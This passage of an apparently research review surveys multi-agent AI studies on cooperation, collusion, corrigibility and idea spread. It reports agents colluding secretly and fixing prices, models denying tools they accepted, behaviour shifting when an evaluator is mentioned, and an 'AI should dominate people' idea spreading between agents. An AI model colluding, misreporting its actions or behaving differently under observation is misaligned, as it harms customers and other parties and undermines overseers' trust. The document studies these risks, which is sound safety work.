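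The ranking may be due to what Tewolde calls strategic legibility, which is how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and act on it. A contract states the new incentives outright, while an agent has to interpret a nested history. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, since it mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58 per cent of cases under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Presenting the same records in a simpler form would test this directly, because the incentives would stay the same.

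Designing a suitable rule was rarely the main obstacle. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, and a group needs only one good proposal. But GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even after the group had chosen it, which helps explain why mediation did worse than contracts before selection and matched them afterwards.

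CoopEval's contracts are also unusually simple. Each sets one payment per move, and software makes the payments without error. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate their own terms in forms ranging from ordinary language to executable code. An outside authority can enforce an agreement only if it can tell what the parties agreed, which is harder with a vague English sentence than with a program.

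To record such details, Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", based on the model cards in which AI companies describe a model's intended use, tests and limitations. A mechanism card would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its theoretical guarantees, the tested implementation, and its performance and safety failures. Someone running an online marketplace could then see that the contract result depends on enforceable payments, and choose another mechanism if the marketplace has none.

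### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike people, computer programs can show each other exactly how they will decide. In a program game, each principal submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the principal's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither principal would gain by submitting a different program.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) begins with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Bill and Rose both submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and Bill earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of a one-round game with no mediator or payments. But according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust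 Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one copy would be enough to end the cooperation, even though the comment doesn't affect what the program does.

A more robust program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), examines the other program's behaviour instead of its text. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No program can exploit it, because a sound proof system cannot prove a false statement.

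It is less obvious what two DupocBots do when they meet, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. If the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" has a short enough proof, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes the statement true. The proof system can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both copies find the proof and cooperate if the search limit is large enough.

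Another option is to run the other program and see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other might never finish. The ε-grounded FairBot, described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), avoids this by cooperating without simulating with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. Each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain eventually ends in cooperation, which every level above copies. A program that always defects against it earns 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that this program also cooperates with proof-based ones, so two principals need not choose the same design.

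All this depends on seeing the parts of a program that determine its behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, Bill might test Rose's program on a fixed list of inputs. If the program can distinguish the real game from the tests, it can pass them all and then defect.

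Language models are hard to make transparent in this way. One reason, given in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), is that if two neural networks each receive the other as input, at least one must take in a network at least as large as itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies. Experimenters can also ask models to write short programs that play on the models' behalf.

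Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) took this last approach in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They first checked whether models could read strategic code. Given one of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the team hid the programs' names, and 84 per cent when it also scrambled the variable names.

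Agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, then wrote programs that played each other in ten-move matches, and rewrote them between matches. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that respond to past moves, similar to tit-for-tat.

This makes it hard to attribute any cooperation to program equilibrium, since ordinary reciprocity was possible both within and between matches. A single game with one move would be a cleaner test, because each program could respond only to the other's code.

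Selection did not reliably favour cooperation in this experiment either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to three types of agent: one instructed to avoid deception, one to use it, and one only to maximise its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the payoff maximisers took over.

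### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents may not need to see each other's code to cooperate if they can learn how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each principal chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference between the two agents is at most that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between their thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. The payoffs are conventional, except that defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5.

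If both principals choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate and each earns 3. If Bill lowers his threshold to 0.9, the gap of 0.1 makes Rose's agent defect 10 per cent of the time. Bill's agent defects 20 per cent of the time, because it sees the same gap and also has a stricter threshold. His average payoff falls to 2.9. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because becoming less cooperative also makes Bill less similar to Rose, so her agent defects more. With a suitable measure of difference, showing the agents this one number can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can.

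In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and asked for a move in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and less above that.

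In the earlier theory, Bill's threshold affected the reported difference, but nothing a model did in this experiment could change its score, so defecting still gave a higher payoff whatever the other player did. The models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. If Rose makes the same choice as Bill with probability *b* and otherwise cooperates, then under the conventional payoffs Bill expects 3 from cooperating and 5(1 − *b*) + *b* from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when *b* is 0.5 or more.

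Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because Bill's choice is evidence about Rose's, but causal decision theorists reject it because his choice does not affect hers. So GPT-5.4 mini is not necessarily making a mistake by always defecting.

The clearer problem is that many models accepted meaningless scores. Kundu and colleagues told the models that a score came from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas or a personality questionnaire. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores supposedly based on random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this part, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised those scores as noise. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the random score was 100 per cent, one about 25 per cent of the time and the other 67 per cent. So for some models, an arbitrary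 score has about as much effect as a meaningful one. Anyone able to forge a high score could get such a model to cooperate while defecting against it.

When similarity scores were based on the models' real answers, the results varied widely with the questions used. Players obtained about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores measured agreement on moral or personality questions, but 2 per cent when they measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge on which the models' answers often differed. The exam figure rose to 62 per cent when the models rated their own similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations, because they judged themselves far more alike than their answers were.

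Kundu and colleagues rank the 72 per cent result second among cooperation mechanisms, just above mediation. But their ranking compares a score from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In CoopEval's own prisoner's dilemma, repetition reached 77 per cent and mediation 83 per cent, and similarity would come fourth. The two studies also used different models, so any ranking across them is rough.

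### When behaviour and theory disagree

Models that fail to cooperate cannot refute a theorem about equilibria, because the theorem concerns what rational players could do, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four CoopEval mechanisms. A model that defects may have misunderstood the rules, or it may have understood them and expected the others to defect. Clearer instructions might help in the first case, but in the second the players need a reason to expect one another to cooperate.

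Theory can also suggest which ability models lack when they fail to cooperate. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) distinguishes agents that predict the opponent's next move and respond to it from agents that also compare the long-run results of different plans. Predicting and responding is enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round, but it generally cannot sustain cooperation in a repeated game, where the benefits of cooperating come in later rounds. Simulations of five repeated games, with models playing copies of themselves, confirmed both theoretical predictions.

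Models can also cooperate more than a theory predicts. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied a market in which competing firms choose how much to produce. When the prompts covered several rounds and presented the game as one in which both sides could gain, the agents tended to cooperate instead of settling at the standard equilibrium. Such cooperation would raise prices for customers. The results depended on the prompts and the models.

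Cooperation under a mechanism is weak evidence that the mechanism works for the reason the theory gives. A better test is to vary a quantity that matters in the theory and see whether behaviour changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues set the probability of another round to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This made little difference under the repetition mechanism. Under the reputation mechanism that showed only the partner's record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the probability rose, although a longer future should make cooperation more attractive. When the reputation mechanism also showed the records of earlier partners, there was no steady trend.

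All three probabilities are above the threshold of 0.5, so the flat result under repetition is compatible with the theory. A probability below the threshold, such as the 0.25 in the stress test of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, would be more informative. Contracts could be tested in the same way. With the conventional payoffs, a penalty of 1 point leaves defection at least as profitable as cooperation, whatever the other player does. If models cooperated as readily under that contract as under one with a penalty of 3, they would be responding to the presence of a contract rather than its terms.

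## How do researchers test for collusion?

Few tests of multi-agent systems have measured collusion. A survey of 32 papers on multi-agent evaluations found that 26 measured miscoordination and only 5 measured collusion. A single author sorted the papers. The count also leaves out economists' pricing experiments, which had begun by 2024, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

All five collusion papers used party games. Three used Avalon or Werewolf, in which a hidden team tries to outwit the other players, and two used word-guessing games played in teams. Games like these are a better test of agents' capability to collude than of their propensity to do so. An agent that wins at Werewolf can keep a secret and mislead a group, and it would need both skills to collude against people. But the rules of Werewolf tell players to deceive each other, so winning is weak evidence that the agent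 would conspire against an employer who had told it to cooperate. To measure propensity, researchers need a setting in which agents can collude but nobody has asked them to.

### Colosseum

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) built such settings from ordinary teamwork. In one, agents acting as software engineers divide up a list of tasks. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours, and picks one task after some discussion. The team gains points for completed tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points if an agent with the wrong skills takes a task or if two agents pick the same one. The other two settings involve scheduling meetings and moving patients through hospitals. All three run on Terrarium, an open-source framework.

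Computer scientists call this kind of task a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each decision belongs to one agent, the decisions affect each other (for example, two agents shouldn't pick the same task), and the aim is the highest total score. Researchers can use a program to calculate the score for any set of choices, including ones the agents didn't make, so they can measure how far the team fell short of the best possible result, which is called regret.

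Suppose a team scored 90 when it could have scored 100. Its regret is 10, but poor communication could have caused that as easily as collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more credit it could have earned by changing only its own choice. If two suspected colluders have an average regret of 1 and the other agents an average of 5, the pair has a "coalition advantage" of 4. Such an advantage can also arise by luck, so the researchers compare it with the result for the same team when no agent has a chance to collude.

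Alongside the action-based measure, a message-based measure used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to read the agents' conversations and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Three people rated 36 of the same transcripts. The model agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual person did, although a sizeable difference could go undetected in a sample of 36.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it to collude. Across 19 models, the average message rating rose by 0.51 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The average coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. Advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, when nine or ten would be expected by chance. It increased in 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own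 joint reward.

In the paper's results, private conversations looked slightly more collusive but did not reliably benefit the pair. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a significant gain in advantage when the team increased its runs from 10 to 50. But the team chose it for more runs because its gain had been large in the first 10, so luck in those runs may have inflated the result.

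Agents' messages may not match their actions for several reasons. Agents may plan to collude but not follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". For example, a pair running on the Chinese model Kimi K2 was told to collude but passed up better options even when it moved first. Agents may also favour each other without writing anything that a judge would recognise as collusion.

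The judge can also misclassify teamwork as collusion. One agent tells another that it is taking a high-priority job that suits its skills, and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. The paper gives this message as an example of unprompted collusion, but a good colleague might write the same thing. One of the judge's three rubrics also treats secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, although the researchers supplied the secrecy in this experiment. The private channel also gives the pair more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from that of secrecy. Giving a control group a second public channel would help separate them.

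The damage from deliberate collusion depended partly on who took part. In the hospital setting, the researchers told some coalitions to lower the whole system's score. Regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 to 0.30 when the coalition included the agent in charge of shared supplies and 0.04 to 0.09 in normal operation. Coalitions of ordinary departments generally did less harm because they had fewer ways to affect the result.

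### Agents that choose to collude

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a private channel without asking whether they wanted it. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would choose to have one. They used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that the cards match a target. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players earn points by collecting apples, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns nothing. Players can also freeze each other for a few turns.

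Before or during play, researchers offer an agent either a private channel or a strategic hint to share with a partner. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepts, it names a partner, who must also agree. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B, always refused.

Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the wording of the offer. The table gives acceptance rates for the private channel in five of the models.

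| Model | Standard offer | Neutral wording | "Unfair" label removed | Ethical concerns added | Ethical concerns and penalties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude no longer refused when the offer used neutral wording, which still described the channel as private but didn't mention unfairness or fighting other players. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that its refusal depended on how the offer described the tool, and point out that anyone supplying such a tool for bad purposes would have no reason to call it unfair. But the neutral offer also leaves out much of what makes accepting wrong, since a player might reasonably assume that it may use any tool the game provides.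 Accepting the neutral offer is therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to cheat than accepting the standard one. Qwen2.5 7B accepted far less often when the word "unfair" was missing, an effect with no obvious ethical explanation.

A model might also accept a collusive tool because it accepts any tool it is offered. To check this, Zeng and Rudzicz offered eight of the models harmless tools that were open to every player, again in neutral wording. Claude and Qwen2.5 72B accepted these at most 37 per cent of the time, compared with 49 to 100 per cent for the collusive tools, so they did not accept every tool. The other six models accepted both kinds every time, so this control cannot distinguish whether they were willing to collude or willing to accept tools in general. The ethical warnings are more informative about these six, because they cut acceptance of the private channel to between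 0 and 3 per cent.

Another control tested whether the tools changed how the agents played. Because players' habits might drift over a long series of games, the researchers compared games before and after the tool arrived with the same stretches of a series that had no tool. In Liar's Bar, the two colluders challenged other players' statements 98 per cent of the time before they received the channel and 31 per cent afterwards, and their average score per game rose from 10 to 32. In the series without a tool, the same two players' challenge rate stayed at 96 per cent and their scores barely changed. The colluders' messages also point to collusion, since about 74 per cent of them included a promise not to challenge each other.

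In Cleanup, the colluders gained little, but the other players' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3. This result is harder to interpret because an earlier version of the paper mentions an "auto-success" addition to the offer in Cleanup that made the colluders' coordination more reliable, while the current version describes the rules as the same with and without the tools.

The current version also tests four newer models in Liar's Bar, where acceptance varied by model, tool and wording. When the tool was described as unfair, Claude Sonnet 5 refused every offer, while Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel but never the hint. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6 per cent of the time and the hint 68 per cent, and GPT-5.5 accepted them 10 and 28 per cent of the time. All four models always accepted the channel when it was described neutrally.

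Mentioning an outside evaluator in the prompt changed some of the models' choices. Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel 100 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned no evaluator, 20 per cent when it said an evaluator could inspect the decision, and 64 per cent when it said an evaluator could not. Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, whether or not the evaluator could inspect the decision.

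Asking agents afterwards whether they had accepted a tool was unreliable. In 72 of 456 follow-up tests, a model denied accepting a tool that system records showed it had accepted, nearly always when the observer would see only the model's own report. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools, so a false denial does not necessarily mean that a model is trying to hide collusion. Researchers should take adoption rates from system records.

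### Collusion over prices

Sellers who keep prices high face something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each can gain by undercutting the others. The standard model of this situation is the Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices at the same time and customers favour the sellers who charge less.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public price list.

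The agreed minimum prices are strong evidence of collusion because the agents wrote down what they were doing. The matching prices are weaker evidence because competition can also lead sellers with identical costs to charge identical prices. The level of the prices is more informative, but Anthropic's brief account of the game does not compare them with a competitive level.

Economists measure this with a score that compares actual profit with two benchmarks:

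collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what sellers earn at the equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what they earn if they set prices as one company. If competitive profit is 20, monopoly profit is 30 and the sellers earn 27, the score is 0.7, because 27 is seven-tenths of the way from 20 to 30. A score of 0 means ordinary competition, 1 means perfect collusion, and a negative score means a price war.

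*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) applied this score to nine language models in markets with two or three sellers over 300 rounds. With two sellers and a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. If two agents both charged 1.47, their prices would be identical, but they would not be colluding. The three proprietary models kept profits above the competitive level even with three sellers, although coordination should be harder in a larger group.

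Lee and Park also examined whether the agents' written reasoning would reveal collusion. They compared the influences that each agent mentioned, such as a rival's price, with the statistical relationships in its actual pricing. The two matched perfectly for GPT-5 in the three-seller market, yet it still priced above the competitive level. The most collusive model described those influences less accurately but reported its cooperative intentions correctly. Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough of a safeguard on its own. Their subtitle makes the stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", but a monitor that looked for stated intentions might well have caught the most collusive model.

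*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces research on collusion by pricing programs back to Calvano and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. The paper describes a later study by Fish and colleagues as the first experiment to test whether language models would do this without instructions to collude.

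*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily such collusion breaks down. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and did not communicate. The researchers made some agents patient by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and others short-sighted by telling them to maximise it over a short period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
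|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The theory of repeated games predicts the effect of patience. The percentages for two and three sellers are not directly comparable, because perfect collusion in Lee and Park's market would raise prices by 31 per cent with two sellers and 46 per cent with three. The jump from two to three sellers may therefore not be an exception to the rule that larger groups collude less.

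In Keppo and colleagues' study, collusion had almost disappeared with five agents, while Anthropic reports it in games with up to eight. The private channel could explain the difference, because explicit agreement makes it easier to coordinate a large group, but so could the newer models. The results from games without private messages may not conflict with the earlier work if the matched prices were close to the competitive level.

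### Collusion or similar reasoning

Copies of one model often make the same choice independently. In GT-HarmBench's Coordination game, for example, many pairs of copies matched only because both picked the first option listed. Two copies that set prices might likewise choose the same round number or textbook markup. Their prices would match, and could be high, even if neither took the other into account.

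The basic method is to compare agents that have an opportunity to collude, such as a private channel, with a control group of the same models that has none. The models are equally similar to each other in both conditions, so similarity alone cannot explain a difference in their behavior. Colosseum and the secret-tools study both use this design. It works less well for pricing, because agents without a private channel can still coordinate through the prices themselves.

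Changing the incentives is more useful there. If Keppo and colleagues' agents had charged high prices out of a shared habit, the short-sighted pairs should have done so too, but their prices were competitive. The result doesn't rule out habit, since an instruction to think about the long run might itself remind the agents of familiar advice to avoid price wars. Researchers can also restrict what sellers know. Sellers that cannot see each other's prices cannot respond to them, so if high prices persist, similarity is the likely cause. Unequal access to market data cut the price increase from 22 to 7 per cent, which suggests that much of the increase depended on the sellers' ability to follow each other.

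One test is to mix different agents, but the results are ambiguous. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a Q-learning program, prices rose only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. Different agents are less likely to share habits, but they may also be worse at reading each other's signals, and either could explain the smaller increase. Pairing a larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 left the increase at 21 per cent, but two versions of one model may reason alike.

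Researchers could add two more controls with little new equipment. One is to compare the prices of sellers from separate runs. If those prices match as closely as the prices of sellers in the same market, interaction does not make prices more similar. Researchers could also force one seller to cut its price for a single round and watch how the others respond. Sellers that sustain high prices by threatening retaliation should punish the cut and later return to the high price, as Calvano and colleagues found in their Q-learning programs. Sellers that arrived at the same price independently would have no reason to retaliate.

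Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should look at outcomes, because customers pay the higher price whatever the reasoning behind it. That is a good reason to measure prices first, but the right remedy still depends on the cause. Monitoring private messages could stop agents from agreeing on minimum prices, but it would not stop sellers from independently reaching the same high price.

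## Can a group of agents be unsafe when each member is safe?

Developers usually test a model's safety by running one copy of it alone. The result carries over to a group only if safety composes, meaning that a group is certain to be safe whenever every member is.

Some properties hold for a team whenever they hold for every member. For example, if no agent in a team ever sends a message outside the company, the team never sends one either. Secrecy doesn't work this way. Suppose a secret is a single digit, 0 or 1. Agent A tosses a coin and posts the result as 0 or 1. Agent B, which knows the secret and the toss, posts 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Each post on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so a monitor that checked each agent separately would pass both. But anyone who sees both posts can work out the secret.

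### Agents that accept correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The off-switch game, a model from 2017, gives an agent three options: act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The agent is unsure how much its action is worth to the human. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting is then worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the human always decides correctly, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. An uncertain agent therefore has a reason to wait. If the human makes mistakes, waiting is worth less, and an agent that is confident enough does better by acting.

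*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to several agents. It calls an agent individually corrigible if, when all the others are off, the agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. It calls a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without random choices, each agent does at least as well by waiting.

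In their introductory example, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. The first system's payoff comes first.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

When the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is individually corrigible. But when the second system acts, the first gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. There is therefore an equilibrium in which both systems act, as well as one in which both wait, and the group counts as incorrigible.

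Agents will not necessarily end up in a bad equilibrium just because one exists. With these payoffs, a system that expects the other either to act or to wait should act only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Two systems that could talk to each other might well agree to wait.

The main theorems assume that the agents are not rivals. Everyone receives the same payoff, and the agents differ only in their beliefs about what it will be. If the values of the agents' actions add up, any number of agents that are each corrigible alone are also corrigible together. Each agent's action then contributes the same amount whatever the others do, so an agent that would wait when alone also waits in a group.

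This can fail when the actions' combined value differs even slightly from the sum of their separate values. Suppose an agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and let *β* measure how error-prone the human is. A lone agent waits when *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent with a mean of 0.4 waits. Suppose two such agents can act, and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum. If one agent acts, the other expects its own action to add 0.55, which is over the limit, so it acts too. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium when both agents have these expectations, even though they want the same thing.

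The proof assumes that the agents choose once, at the same time, with fixed beliefs that each knows the other holds. The result for non-additive values covers only two agents, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether larger groups do better or worse. Their definition also counts a group as incorrigible if an agent switches itself off without asking, which few people would consider dangerous. An earlier model in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) also let two agents ask a human for supervision, but covered narrower cases.

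*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that small changes to the model can make even a lone agent incorrigible, such as repeating the game, letting the human act irrationally or attaching a cost to feedback. The theorems establish that individual corrigibility is not enough in principle, but they involve no language models and cannot be used to estimate how often real groups would fail.

### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

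Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested the same question on language models. They gave 12 business tasks both to a single agent and to an "AI organisation", a team of agents with different roles that all ran on the same model. Ten of the tasks were to write a consultancy proposal, and were based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to raise its profits, and the lender in the real case had done so through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to build software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In both, the business goal conflicted with people's welfare, because false stories attracted more views than true ones and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

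A language model graded the proposals on business value and on how well they followed the principles Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. The ethics gap was partly due to single agents refusing more often, since a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But excluding refusals only narrowed the gap from 2.92 points to 2.27 on a seven-point scale. Human raters also scored the organisations' proposals lower, at an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

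The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did not consider how the whole plan would affect people, while a single agent was given the whole problem. Second, when an agent did raise concerns, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Reviewers did not help much either. In one news project, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

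The size of the gap depended on the model. The table shows the organisations' average score minus the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
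| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and organisations nearly closed in two settings. It did not change in the third, where both became more ethical by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did, but the two OpenAI models mostly showed none. This is weak evidence that groups of these OpenAI models are safe when each member is, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in organisations, and GPT-5 Mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

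These results show that a single agent's score can be a poor guide to how a team running on the same model will behave. They show less clearly that every member of the team was safe. An agent that calculates the profits from a discriminatory lending plan could be at fault. But a tester who saw only its spreadsheet might find nothing wrong, just as a monitor would pass either post on its own in the coin-toss example.

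### Ideas that spread between agents

A group can also become unsafe because one unsafe member influences the rest. Tests of the other agents in isolation would miss this, though it is not strictly a case of safe members forming an unsafe group.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. The researchers had a language model write and repeatedly revise such ideas, keeping the versions that spread best. They then gave one idea to one of six agents on a shared coding project. Another agent counted as converted if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

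Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. A devotion to whales spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they began writing whale-translation software. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

In a second setting, agents met in pairs and afterwards kept only what they had written to files. An idea spreads exponentially if each converted agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability of converting each new contact. For ideas that asked agents to carry out a specific action, the measured *p* was 55 per cent when the converted agent had stored the idea in the file that holds its core instructions, so two contacts each would be enough. When the agent had stored the idea elsewhere, *p* was 17 per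 cent, so about six contacts would be needed. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible to these ideas as Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater capability did not reliably protect a model.

Agents often changed an idea as they retold it over longer chains. One message started as a claim that agents depend on American technology and ended as a claim that they depend on the Linux systems they were running on.

The spread was easy to reduce. Adding a paragraph to the agents' instructions that warned about self-spreading ideas made them almost immune, even when the researchers revised the ideas to overcome the warning. Some warned agents even persuaded converted ones to delete the idea. The ideas also failed to spread through ordinary posts in a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On the real site, the team found several attempts to spread ideas, but none was very successful. Papadopoulos and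 colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a Cooperative AI Foundation blog post, Will Anderson suggests that these results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the way ideas spread in practice. A model wrote the ideas on request, whereas ideas that arose among working agents might suit their situation better. Designers would also have to know what to warn against.

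A warning might not help at all against a bias that never appears openly in the messages. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first agent in a chain of six to love a particular three-digit number and share its enthusiasm. Certain numbers make a model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite, for reasons not fully understood. The team discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked each agent for its favourite animal.

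The bias persisted along the chain but became much weaker. Averaged over the ten numbers most strongly linked to lions, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent about twice as often. The paper also reports increases of up to 437 times for the sixth agent, but those are relative to a model that had no conversation, and talking about random numbers also raised the rates. Only three of the ten animals tested still showed a significant effect at the sixth agent.

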